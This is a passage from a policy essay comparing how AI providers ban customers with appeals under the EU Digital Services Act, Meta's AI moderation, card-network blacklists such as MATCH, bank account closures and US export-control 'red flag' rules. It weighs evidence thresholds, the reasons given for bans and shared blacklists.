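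The 85% and 88% figures make platforms look worse than the evidence warrants. If a platform doesn't hand over the content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default, and it did so 7,378 times. Those users won because the platform sent nothing, so their wins are weak evidence about whether the original decisions were right. Where the Appeals Centre could read the content, the users' success rate was lower, at 59%.

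The platforms' own reversal rates vary widely. According to Maynard, the shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users challenged, TikTok 46% and YouTube just under 10%. Some of this variation must come from what people complain about, since a shop that takes down a product may restore it once the seller sends the right document. Google Search recorded 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose how many succeeded. YouTube also suspended 1.5 million users for filing complaints it judged plainly unfounded, which shows that an easy appeals process attracts many bad appeals.

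Account suspensions are the closest match to an AI ban, and outside review of them barely works. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions and found over 5,000 eligible, but it could examine the content in fewer than 150 of those cases. Platforms sometimes claimed they couldn't find the content, or sent only the user's short profile biography. The 35% success rate may not be representative of suspensions in general, because the platforms in effect chose which cases the reviewers could examine.

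Winning does not guarantee that the user gets the account back. Platforms do not consistently tell the Appeals Centre whether they follow its decisions, though TikTok reported that it had implemented one finding that a Romanian user's post was not hate speech. A default decision also gives a platform no new reason to change its mind. The average case takes 65 days, and at that pace Belo's employees would have been without Claude for about two months instead of 15 hours.

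### Meta's use of AI to ban users and hear appeals

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take a larger role in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into what followed. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

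Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English from Portugal to nearly a million followers, lost their accounts over alleged fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Since the Hansons live in the EU, Article 20 should have entitled them to a decision supervised by qualified staff. They could also have gone to an outside body, although Meta's message implied otherwise. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents and contacted its employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the Times intervened.

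Meta denies that AI does the job worse. Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the Times that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

If his numbers are right, they are a good argument for using AI in the first decision. But with a 13% improvement, the AI would still wrongly ban 87 people for every 100 that human staff would have wrongly banned, and he did not give the starting rate.

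The numbers are a much weaker reason to use AI for the appeal, because a second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose human reviewers misjudge 20% of cases and an AI reviewer only 17%. If the human reviewers' errors are independent of those of the AI that issued the bans, they will clear 80 of 100 wrongly banned people. An AI reviewer trained on the same examples as the first AI may flag the same innocent posts again and clear only 10, despite its lower average error rate. A random audit of rejected appeals would show whether this happens.

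Meta's earlier error figures are also difficult to compare. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes a Meta executive who estimated that one or two in ten of the company's removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta later reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures could be true. If Meta removes one post in 200 and a tenth of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes 0.05% of all posts. Only the executive's estimate helps someone judge how far to trust a removal, because it measures errors as a share of removals rather than of all content.

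The same article retells Canadian news reports about Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman who lost her Meta accounts in September 2026. She appealed, and within minutes learned that Meta had closed the case. She then paid $14.99 for a subscription she believed would get her human support, but reached another chatbot. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was justified, but she had no real chance to contest it.

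The European Commission may eventually force changes. According to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), the Commission's preliminary findings treat effective appeals as a core duty, and companies that fall short could be fined up to 6% of global revenue.

### How a private conversation differs from a public post

When a platform removes a post, the user, the company and an outside reviewer can all read the same words. Appeals Centre Europe decided one case in which TikTok had suspended a Dutch user for a post praising throwing a brick into someone's apartment. Its reviewers needed only the post and TikTok's rules to agree that the post incited violence.

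An AI ban is sometimes just as simple to review. OpenAI's ban on the researcher log4j depended largely on whether its rules forbade reverse engineering, which an outsider could have determined from the rules and the relevant chats. A ban is harder to review when the evidence is a pattern. For suspensions, the Appeals Centre asks for the last item that broke the rules. In the town-hall example, that would be a harmless-looking question about when a councillor holds meetings. A reviewer would need several days of conversations, and perhaps evidence about linked accounts, to understand the provider's suspicion. Some social platforms already argue that repeated violations fall outside Article 21. The Appeals Centre rejects that argument, but an AI provider would have even more reason to make it.

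The customer may not have seen the evidence either. Someone who used ChatGPT personally can at least remember the conversations, but the maker of the language app may never have read the request that caused the ban. The provider could send the app maker a copy, but this might expose a learner's private messages. Sending the evidence to an outside reviewer might also expose a firm's trade secrets. Consent solves most of these problems when an individual asks for a review, but fewer of them when a business asks and its end users never agreed to one.

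Other people can also see public posts and report them. If someone reports a scam on Facebook and Meta wrongly restores the scammer's account, people who see the scam can report it again. In the disputes it could examine about content that platforms had left up, the Appeals Centre sided with the people who reported it 63% of the time. When an AI provider wrongly restores the account of a fraudster who writes scam emails in private, nobody outside the company can see the mistake, so it may do harm for longer.

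Other cases are difficult on social media too, such as those involving hacked accounts. The Appeals Centre doesn't accept disputes about them, so people in Rodney's position cannot use it. An AI provider's customer whose API key was stolen would also need a reviewer with more power to investigate.

The comparison therefore supports giving customers reasons and human review when an AI provider bans them. An outside body hearing appeals against these bans would need much fuller records than the Appeals Centre asks for. It would also need a way to make companies supply those records, because companies have little incentive to do so if they can ignore a default decision.

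### Whether reasons help people avoid detection

Companies often object that explaining a ban shows misusers what to change. If a provider tells a scammer that it detected forty nearly identical emails within an hour, the scammer will send the next batch more slowly and vary the wording. The scammer can also open cheap accounts to see which ones get banned and why. Detailed reasons help innocent people, but many of the people who receive them may be guilty.

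Whether giving banned customers detailed reasons does more good than harm depends on how many of them are misusers. Suppose a wrongful ban does 1 unit of harm to an innocent customer, or 0.02 if an appeal succeeds within a day, and banning a misuser prevents 9 units. Suppose also that 20% of innocent customers win their appeals without reasons, and that detailed reasons raise this to 80% but teach a fifth of the misusers how to return undetected. On average, the reasons then reduce harm by about 0.6 units for each innocent customer and increase it by 1.8 units for each misuser. They reduce total harm only if fewer than about 25% of the banned accounts belong to misusers.

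Giving general reasons changes the balance. The provider could name the rule, the dates and the kind of activity, and say whether a person reviewed the case, without describing how the system found it. For example, it could write "requests for phishing emails between 3 and 5 June, from one of your API keys". An honest company can then check its logs and discover a stolen key. A scammer learns little because they already know about the emails. If general reasons let 60% of innocent customers win their appeals and help only 1% of misusers, they are worth giving as long as misusers make up less than about 81% of the banned accounts.

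The Digital Services Act follows roughly this approach. Article 17 requires reasons that are as specific as is "reasonably possible" and that let the user contest the decision effectively, but it doesn't require the company to reveal how its detector works. It also exempts deceptive bulk advertising, where nearly every recipient of an explanation would be a spammer. A provider shouldn't extend that exemption to every ban, because it can't be sure in advance which of its categories contain mostly guilty people.

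Even general reasons can reveal too much during an investigation. If OpenAI had explained its case to one member of the Russian group behind the supposed think tank before finding the other accounts, the rest of the group could have hidden their activity. Delaying notice reduces this risk. When authorities order a service to hand over a user's information, the Act lets them omit their reasons to protect a criminal investigation and set a later time for the service to inform the user. A provider could similarly close an account at once and withhold the detailed reasons for, say, two weeks. The delay needs a fixed end and should be used only for an actual investigation. Even so, a business that can't operate without the model may not survive the wait.

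For the gravest misuse, giving even general reasons may be too risky. If a misuser could do 9,999 units of harm instead of 9, the general reasons in the example would be worth giving only if fewer than about 0.4% of the banned accounts belonged to misusers. A better solution is to have an independent reviewer see the whole file. *Mathews* contains a modest precedent. Benefit recipients could not personally read the medical reports in their files, but any representative they chose, even a friend, could. The U.S. Supreme Court found the restriction curious but thought it did little damage.

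A file on suspected bioweapons work would have to go to a reviewer whom both the provider and the customer could trust, and whose pay did not depend on the outcome. The reviewer could tell whether the evidence supported the provider's conclusion, but might not know of an innocent explanation. To find one, the reviewer could ask open questions about the customer's work without revealing which request caused the alarm. A vaccine researcher could then describe a project and name a laboratory that would confirm it. This kind of review protects the customer less well than seeing the accusation would, and it costs more than an automated appeal, so providers should reserve it for the few cases where secrecy really matters.

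### When an appeal justifies acting on weaker evidence

An appeal can lower the threshold for a ban because it reduces W, the harm to an innocent customer. Take the earlier example in which a permanent wrongful ban costs 1, a misuser would do 9 units of harm and the threshold is 10%. Suppose also that 5% of misusers talk their way back in on appeal. The threshold then depends on how well the appeal works for everyone else:

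| Appeal | Threshold for the first decision |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| All innocent customers appeal, and 80% return within a day, having lost 0.02 | 2.5% |
| The same, but they return after 65 days, having lost 0.9 | 9.7% |
| Only half of innocent customers appeal, and 80% of those return within a day | 6.6% |
| All of them appeal, but the reviewer repeats the detector's mistakes and restores only 10% within a day | 9.5% |

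With a good appeal that takes a day, the provider can act on a quarter of the evidence it would otherwise need. An appeal that takes two months or merely repeats the first decision justifies almost no reduction. The lower standard is reasonable only for a decision the provider treats as provisional. After hearing the customer's answer, the provider should meet the ordinary threshold before making the ban permanent, since no later review will catch its mistakes.

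A lower standard of proof can also overwhelm the appeals process that justified it, because more bans lead to more appeals. If a team can decide 1,000 appeals a day and 1,500 arrive, after a month the queue will be 15,000 appeals long and the wait about two weeks. This is a practical concern, since Anthropic received roughly 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. A provider that relies on quick appeals should publish how long they take and raise the standard for new bans when the queue grows.

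Some harm happens before even a fast appeal can help. If a hospital's booking system fails, getting the account back the next morning does not recover a missed appointment. An appeal also cannot undo a referral to the police, and it comes too late if the company has already deleted the user's data, as Meta threatened to do with the Hansons' information. In these cases, the provider needs strong evidence before it acts, or it should choose a step it can reverse.

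The person reviewing an appeal may also have no evidence to examine. If a customer has zero data retention, the provider may not have kept the prompts that led to the ban, so the reviewer could only trust the first decision. The provider could arrange in advance to keep flagged requests until the appeal period ends. If it does not keep them, it should not rely on appeals to correct its mistakes.

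## Numerical triggers and shared blacklists in payment networks

Banks share lists of the merchants they have expelled, and each entry lasts five years, so a shop that loses its card payments often can't switch to another bank as easily as a customer who loses one AI provider can usually switch to another. Banks also close ordinary accounts on suspicion, frequently without explaining why.

Several companies take part in a card payment. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, sets the rules and connects the banks. The issuing bank gives the buyer a card. The acquiring bank, or acquirer, handles payments for the merchant, often through a processor such as Stripe. If the buyer disputes a payment, the issuing bank can reverse it. This reversal is called a chargeback.

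### How the lists work

Mastercard's list is called MATCH and Visa's is called VMSS. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires an acquirer that drops a merchant to add the merchant to MATCH within five days if the acquirer has "reason to believe" that one of the listed grounds applies. Visa gives acquirers until the end of the next business day. Entries identify the owners, so a search will probably still find someone who starts a new company under another name.

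Acquirers must search the lists before they sign a merchant. According to Mastercard's *MATCH Pro*, new entries reach all acquirers in real time. If an acquirer searched for a merchant within the past year and found nothing, Mastercard alerts that acquirer when another one adds the merchant. A mistaken entry can therefore reach an acquirer that has already accepted the merchant.

Officially, a blacklist entry is only a warning. Mastercard lets acquirers take on listed merchants, and Visa forbids them to refuse a merchant solely because of a listing. Visa doesn't vouch for the accuracy of the entries. But according to Stripe's *Terminated merchant files*, most processors automatically reject listed businesses and their owners, and Stripe generally turns them away too.

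The penalties encourage acquirers to list merchants when in doubt. An acquirer that fails to list a merchant may have to pay Mastercard, and may lose a dispute with the next bank that signs the merchant. Mastercard can also penalise acquirers that leave false data uncorrected or use the threat of listing to collect money from merchants, but an acquirer that lists an innocent merchant in good faith faces little risk.

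Getting off a list early is hard. Mastercard removes an entry if the acquirer that added it reports a mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor card-data security has since met the standard. Visa accepts only the first reason and hears no appeals from merchants. The acquirer that listed a merchant therefore usually decides whether the listing was wrong. Mastercard does require the acquirer to answer a removal request within 30 days and to disclose the reason code, which is more information than OpenAI gave rvarella.

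### Numbers, facts and judgments

Some grounds for listing are purely numerical. Stripe describes the MATCH limit for chargebacks as more than 1% of a month's sales and at least $5,000. Mastercard's own February 2025 rules set the limit at 1.5%, with a three-month lookback period.

| | MATCH (Mastercard's 2025 rules) | VMSS (as Stripe describes it) |
|---|---|---|
| Chargebacks or disputes | Over 1.5% of sales, totalling at least $5,000 | At least 1,000 disputes and 1.8% of sales in a month |
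| Fraud | At least 8% of sales by value, with 10 or more fraudulent payments totalling at least $5,000 | At least $250,000 and 1.8% of sales by value in a month |
| Chance to fix the problem first | Not part of the test | Visa's test applies only if the merchant "didn't adequately remediate" |

Other grounds depend on facts that someone else has established. One of Visa's grounds for listing a merchant is an owner's fraud conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in court. (Stripe gives the same ground for MATCH, but Mastercard's 2025 rules omit it.) For "illegal transactions", the acquirer makes the judgment itself, without needing a court ruling. Yet a conviction and an acquirer's reasonable belief both put a merchant on the list for five years.

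Stripe gives the example of a business with 125 Mastercard sales and 6 chargebacks worth $6,250 in one month. Its chargeback rate is 4.8%, so it qualifies for MATCH if its acquirer drops it. It would also qualify under Mastercard's three-month version, because even with 375 sales over the three months and no further chargebacks, its rate would be 1.6%.

The business would still qualify for the list even if it later won the disputes. Winning five of the six, for example, would leave it with one chargeback of about $1,040, or 0.8% of its sales, which is below both limits. The numbers prove that six buyers disputed their payments, but they don't show whether the buyers were right.

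Numerical limits have one advantage over a bank's judgment. A merchant can calculate its own rate each week and fix its refund policy before it reaches the limit. An AI provider's customers can't do this, because providers don't publish their thresholds.

Low limits are hard on small businesses, however. Suppose a furniture shop makes 125 sales a month at $2,500 each, and 0.5% of its buyers dispute the payment. Two disputes in a month would put it over the limit Stripe describes. This would happen by chance in 13% of months, and at least once in 81% of years. A chain with 12,500 monthly sales and the same dispute rate would practically never exceed 1%. The shop goes on the list only if its acquirer also drops it, but a month over the limit gives the acquirer a reason to do so. Visa avoids this problem by setting a minimum of 1,000 disputes.

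### What a numerical trigger for AI misuse would count

A chargeback starts with a complaint from someone outside the acquiring bank. AI providers seldom hear from the victims of misuse, so a numerical trigger would mostly count flags from the providers' own classifiers.

Suppose a provider bans any customer who gets at least five flags in a month, if those flags exceed 1% of the customer's requests. Its classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of an ordinary customer's requests and 5% of a toxicologist's. An ordinary customer who sends 200 requests a month has about a one in 700 chance of being wrongly banned that month. A toxicologist who sends the same number has about a 97% chance, so requiring several flags protects only the ordinary customer.

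A determined misuser could avoid the trigger by sending 600 harmless requests along with five for phishing emails, which would keep the flagged share below 1%. The provider could drop the percentage and count only the flags, but then it would ban most large apps. It would also have to decide whether five spam messages are as serious as five questions about growing a pathogen. Mastercard's limits partly account for harm by including the money involved, while a count of flags gives every violation equal weight.

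Since July 2026, Mastercard has required acquirers to investigate a merchant within 72 hours when signs of a scam pass a numerical threshold, and to cut it off only if they confirm the activity. Checkout.com, a payment processor, lists some of the thresholds in *What changes is Mastercard making to its scam monitoring program?* For a new merchant with more than 500 transactions a month, one is that over 5% of purchases end in a refund or chargeback within 30 days. Another is that two issuing banks each report a payment in which someone manipulated the cardholder.

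AI providers would benefit from copying this approach. They can reasonably use a count of flags to choose which accounts a person reviews first, and a report from outside the company would add evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. Providers should also subtract from the count any flags they later find to be wrong, which Mastercard does not do for chargebacks that merchants win.

### Why banks close accounts quietly

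Banks must also watch for crime by their own account holders. American banks report suspicious payments to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The rule, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, covers payments of at least $5,000 when the bank knows, suspects or "has reason to suspect" that they involve, for example, criminal money or an attempt to avoid reporting rules. A bank can therefore break the rule by failing to report a payment that its staff should have found suspicious, even if they noticed nothing.

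A payment can also be suspicious because it is unusual for that customer and the bank, after examining the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation. Asking the customer would often be the obvious way to find one, but the bank is not allowed to disclose that it has filed a report, or anything that would show that one exists. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) notes that this secrecy keeps customers from learning the grounds for suspicion even as the bank sees more and more about them.

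The law also makes reporting the safer choice, because a bank may be breaking the law if it fails to report and is protected from being sued if it reports an innocent customer. A low standard is defensible for the report itself, as it is for a referral to the police, but it becomes a problem when the bank also closes the account on the same evidence.

No rule requires a bank to close the account of a customer it has reported. ABA Banking Journal (2024), published by the American Bankers Association, says that the duty to report is not in itself a reason to close an account, and that no algorithm closes one without human review. But a bank that keeps a customer it has reported may have to explain that choice to regulators if the customer turns out to be a criminal. Closing the account removes that risk, and sending a form letter avoids awkward questions about the report. ABA Banking Journal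 (2022) questioned how fair it was to close an account after a machine's alert without making a tailored effort to learn whether the customer had an explanation.

Regulators have since tried to narrow both problems. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes their October 2025 explanation that a payment close to $10,000, the level at which banks must report cash transactions, does not by itself require a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026) followed in September, after people complained to regulators that bank staff did not know what they could tell customers. In a letter to banks about the statement, the Federal Reserve confirmed that a bank may tell a customer it is closing the account for potentially fraudulent or other suspicious activity, as long as it doesn't reveal a report.

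The statement changed no law, so banks could have said this much before it, and they can still choose to say nothing. AI providers have less excuse for not explaining a ban, since no comparable general rule stops them.

### Who loses their accounts

Britain has the clearest figures. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, reports in *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) that firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial crime reasons in 2024/25, up from 45,091 in 2016/17. This tenfold rise could reflect more crime, better detection or more cautious banks, and the total doesn't show how many of the customers were guilty. It also excludes closures for other reasons, and the FCA says it does not routinely count all closed accounts.

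Banks close business accounts more often than personal ones. The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority’s debanking report* reports results from a 2023 FCA study of 34 firms. Excluding the most extreme firms, banks closed up to 6.9% of their business accounts and up to 3.4% of their personal ones. They also declined up to 35.7% of applications for basic accounts, which are for people who can't get an ordinary account, often because of a poor credit history. People with few other options were therefore among those most likely to be refused an account.

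The reasons were overwhelmingly financial crime and dormant accounts. JD Supra's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Reports on Payment Account Access and Closures* summarises a later report by the regulator. That report found no evidence that firms had closed accounts over lawful political views, but it did find that firms used "reputational risk" to mean different things.

Some closures were clearly unjustified. According to Which?'s *What is de-banking and could it happen to you?*, Britain's financial ombudsman upheld a third of complaints about closures in 2023-24, up from about a quarter in each of the three years before. As with appeals against AI bans, we can infer little from this about closures that nobody challenged. In the US, Lieber and Bernard write in *Banks are closing customer accounts, with little explanation* that customers named in suspicious activity reports are probably innocent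 most of the time. Fortune (2023) reports that people whose banks drop them can go weeks without their accounts and credit cards, though the banks eventually return their money.

### New limits on closing accounts

Since 28 April 2026, British payment firms, including banks, have had to give 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended contract signed on or after that date. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require a notice "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand why the firm is ending the contract. The notice must also explain how to complain, including to the ombudsman where the customer has that right. For older contracts, the minimum is still two months.

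The exceptions for suspected crime remove the whole notice, including the reasons. They apply in two cases:

- The firm has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use its payment service in connection with a serious crime.
- The firm reasonably believes that the customer, while providing goods or services to others, has done something that involves or is likely to involve an offence, and that the payment service was part of it.

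A firm also owes no notice if it can't complete its legal checks on the customer, if immigration law requires the closure, or if the authorities order it. If a customer harassed staff or gave false information to get the contract, the firm can skip the 90 days' notice but must still send its reasons without delay.

The Treasury's first draft required a reasonable belief for serious crime too. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025) says the department lowered the standard to reasonable suspicion after the industry objected that belief would be too hard to establish. Graver accusations therefore require less proof, as the threshold formula would often recommend, but the customers who face them also have the least chance to respond.

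DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) notes that none of the exceptions covers a firm's concerns about credit or reputation, so those closures need the full 90 days. The law firm also recommends an opt-out that lets larger businesses and their payment firms agree to waive the rules. A similar rule for AI would do little for big app makers if providers wrote that opt-out into their standard terms.

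American measures limit the reasons for which a bank may close an account, but they don't set a standard for how sure it must be that a customer has committed a crime. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", the closing of accounts over customers' politics, religion or lawful business. The order directed bank regulators to stop using reputation risk in their supervision and to look for banks that had dropped customers on such grounds. In December 2025, the regulator of national banks reported that the nine largest had restricted services to some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023.

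*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes Article 76(5) of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027. If a bank uses an automated system in its customer checks, any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer must be "subject to meaningful human intervention". The customer can also get an explanation and challenge the decision. A bank would presumably not satisfy this rule by having someone approve thousands of alerts a day without reading them, but regulators will have to decide how much reading is enough.

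### Pressure on lawful games

Payment companies can also affect content that no court has found illegal. In July 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout asked them to stop serving game stores that sold games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for PC games, then banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many adult games. Itch.io, a smaller store, hid all its adult games from search, including many that nobody had complained about, while it reviewed them.

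Mastercard denied responsibility, saying it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game stores, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Visa likewise said it made no moral judgments about lawful purchases. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly and had dealt with the processors instead. Valve said the processors had rejected its policy of selling any legal game and cited a Mastercard rule against payments that could damage the brand.

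Both accounts could be true. If a network writes a broad rule and leaves banks to guess what it covers, a cautious bank will forbid more than the network asked for. A store that resisted would also have had reason to fear being listed on MATCH, because the "violation of standards" ground covers prohibited practices in the same part of Mastercard's rulebook. Similarly, if an AI provider threatens an app maker's whole account over a vague rule, the app maker may ban a novelist whose use the provider would have allowed.

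### A shared list of banned AI customers

AI providers could set up their own version of MATCH. Its main benefit would be to stop misusers from moving to a competitor. In the earlier example, a ban prevented only a fifth of a scammer's 9 units of harm, because the scammer could do the rest with another company's model.

Suppose that a shared list raised the share of harm prevented to four fifths, which is another 5.4 units for each scammer. Suppose also that an innocent customer's loss rose from 1 unit to 10, because the customer would lose every major provider instead of one. The threshold is 36% for the ban alone, but 9/(9 + 5.4), or about 63%, for also listing the customer. If the scammer could switch to an open-weight model and the list prevented only another 1.8 units, the threshold for listing would be 83%. A provider would therefore need much stronger evidence to list a customer than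 to ban one.

MATCH requires no such extra evidence. If AI providers copied it, one company's mistake would spread to the others. Suppose that each of five providers wrongly bans 1,000 different customers a year, and that all of these customers want to use all five providers. The number of wrongful exclusions would rise from 5,000 to 25,000 if every provider banned everyone on a shared list.

Copied entries could also look like new evidence. If Anthropic banned someone because OpenAI had listed them, and then added its own entry, a third provider would see two accusations that came from a single decision. Each entry should therefore record whether the provider that added it found the misuse independently.

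OpenAI took 11 days to admit that it had wrongly banned log4j, the researcher who took apart his television's software. If AI providers shared a blacklist with Mastercard's five-day deadline, others would have seen the accusation of "cyber abuse" before OpenAI withdrew it. A provider that waits until an appeal is over before listing a customer would avoid some of these mistakes, but not those its own reviewers repeat on appeal.

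Providers would also have trouble telling who was on the list. A merchant has a tax number and a registered address, but many AI customers have only an email address and a payment card. A scammer can replace both, while relatives who share the scammer's card could be matched by mistake and would find it hard to explain. Matching people by name is also unreliable. Huyut tested it by comparing invented bank customers with the British and EU sanctions lists. A standard name search found only 69% of the listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. It also raised alerts for 1,653 of the 11,000 innocent customers, though real banks would see a lower rate of false alerts because Huyut had included many people with similar names. Checking birth dates still left 298 of these customers under suspicion, and AI providers often don't know their customers' birth dates.

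Providers already share some information about misuse. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Companies also match uploads against shared fingerprints of known child abuse images. This information identifies files or methods of attack rather than customers, so an error is less likely to follow an innocent person from one company to another. No major provider has announced a general list of banned customers.

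American banks use an arrangement that falls between these two kinds of sharing. Wolters Kluwer's *Regulations to encourage cooperation* explains that they may tell one another about people they suspect of money laundering or terrorism. A bank must first notify FinCEN, renew that notice after a year, and confirm that it can keep the information secure and will use it only for permitted purposes. AI providers could do the same for a few grave kinds of misuse, such as attempts to make a pathogen. A provider that received a name would check its own records and act only if it found evidence there. Leaving the decision to each provider would also be safer for the companies, because competitors who agree to refuse the same customers may break antitrust law.

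## Red flags and the duty to inquire in export controls

A warning about a customer can justify asking questions without justifying a refusal of service, and American export law has long worked this way. Exporters of machine tools, chips and chemicals with both civilian and military uses rarely see what a buyer does with the goods. They can turn down an order without proving anything against the buyer, but the government can punish them for ignoring signs that something is wrong.

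The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces these export controls. Some exports need a government licence because of what the item is or where it is going. Others need one only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user, such as a missile programme or a company that supplies one.

### What counts as knowledge

Under section 772.1 of the export regulations (15 CFR 772.1), as quoted in the law firm Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications*, a seller has knowledge of a fact if it is certain of the fact or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from the seller's conscious disregard of facts it had or its "willful avoidance of facts". According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, the "high probability" wording has been in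 the export rules since 1996 and targets wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true.

The regulations don't say how high the probability must be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". BIS thought this would change nothing in practice, because companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable. Many of the companies and associations that commented called it a substantive change. BIS withdrew the proposal in a Federal Register notice of the same name (2006), so a seller who puts the chance of a forbidden use at 55% still can't be sure whether that counts as knowledge.

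BIS also argued in 2004 that the wording hardly mattered, because a business with some reason to believe that a sale needed a licence would apply for one or drop the sale, whichever phrase the definition used. That is probably true, and it hurts innocent buyers. If sellers refuse a sale at 20% suspicion, a legal standard of 50% doesn't protect the buyers they turn away. Sellers have a financial reason to be this cautious, since refusing an honest buyer usually loses them only the sale, while an illegal export can bring a large penalty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year mentions a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems and a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, both for exports to blacklisted companies.

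### What a seller must do about a red flag

In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells sellers to start by looking for red flags, which are facts that suggest a prohibited use and should be explained before the sale proceeds. One example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. BIS says red flags should cause "reasonable suspicion", which is a low standard. If the seller sees none, it may rely on what the buyer says and has no general duty to investigate.

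If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about the product's use, user and destination. It must not "self-blind", for instance by having its sales staff tell buyers not to discuss what they want the product for. Such a policy doesn't protect the company from liability, and officials usually treat it as a reason for a harsher penalty. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a sales representative's doubts have to reach somebody with authority to stop the order.

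The seller then looks at all the information again. If the buyer has explained the red flag, the sale can proceed. If not, the seller should either drop the sale or give BIS the facts and wait, typically by applying for a licence. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge when it shipped.

Under this procedure, nobody has to show that the buyer planned anything illegal. The bakery may have a good reason for wanting lasers, but it loses the order if it won't give one. This is fair if the buyer has the relevant facts and can easily disclose them, and much less fair otherwise.

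Many of the official red flags have close counterparts at an AI provider:

| Red flag for an exporter | Counterpart for an AI provider | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The product doesn't fit the buyer's line of business | A translation agency asks about flaws in power-station software | It is translating a security manual |
| The order names a freight forwarder as the final destination | The account belongs to a gateway that passes on other people's requests | The gateway knows its users and can identify them |
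| A new buyer shares senior managers with a blacklisted firm | A new account shares staff with a customer the provider banned | A former employee has started a separate business |
| The buyer is reluctant to say what the product is for | The customer won't describe its project | A client has required secrecy |

A long list of red flags can make almost any unusual customer look suspicious. BIS had 12 official flags in 2004 and now has 29. One of the original 12, that the buyer has "little or no business background", applies to nearly every start-up. In 2004, some companies complained that BIS wanted to add flags without explaining when each one mattered. An AI provider that copied the list would have the same problem unless it told its reviewers what would clear each flag.

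The depth of the inquiry should depend on the seller's relationship with the customer. In its 2004 proposal, BIS expected a manufacturer that negotiated the sale of custom equipment to ask more than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. An AI provider that negotiates a large contract can similarly ask about the customer's business before signing.

### Visits to buyers

The government sometimes verifies a buyer's answers with an end-use check, in which an official visits the foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine or that it is using the goods as it promised. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its annual report. It carried out only 54 of them before shipment and the rest afterwards. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks.

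BIS published those totals without saying how many buyers passed. The State Department has a separate programme for weapons exports called Blue Lantern. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, fewer than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in the 2025 fiscal year had unfavourable results. Officials tend to check the deals that worry them, so that figure doesn't show how common dishonesty is among all weapons buyers.

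The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) explains how BIS rates its checks on buyers. "Favorable" means the buyer complied with the rules, and "unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the goods. Staff should put the buyer on an internal watch list for closer screening after an unfavorable or unverified rating, but they are required to open an investigation only if the rating is unfavorable.

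The auditors examined checks in China and Hong Kong and found serious gaps. In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports for a check after shipment, or roughly one in 10,000. Of the 642 checks it had selected over five years, 99 were still open. Staff had never carried out 23 of these and had left the other 76 open past their deadlines, half of those for more than a year. As a result, staff failed to add buyers to the watch list after 13 unsatisfactory checks. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, partly because the tracking software can't send reminders.

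After the auditors reported the 23 missing checks, BIS marked the buyers for extra scrutiny before any future exports. That may be prudent, but an honest Chinese buyer could now attract suspicion because an American official never visited. An AI provider could easily make the same mistake. If a customer answers every question and the answers then wait in a queue, the flag is unresolved only because of the provider. A provider that pauses access should set a deadline for reading the answers, and restore access if it misses the deadline without good reason.

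### The Unverified List and the Entity List

BIS also publishes lists of foreign buyers that sellers must treat with caution. Two of these, the Unverified List and the Entity List, are based on very different evidence.

| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
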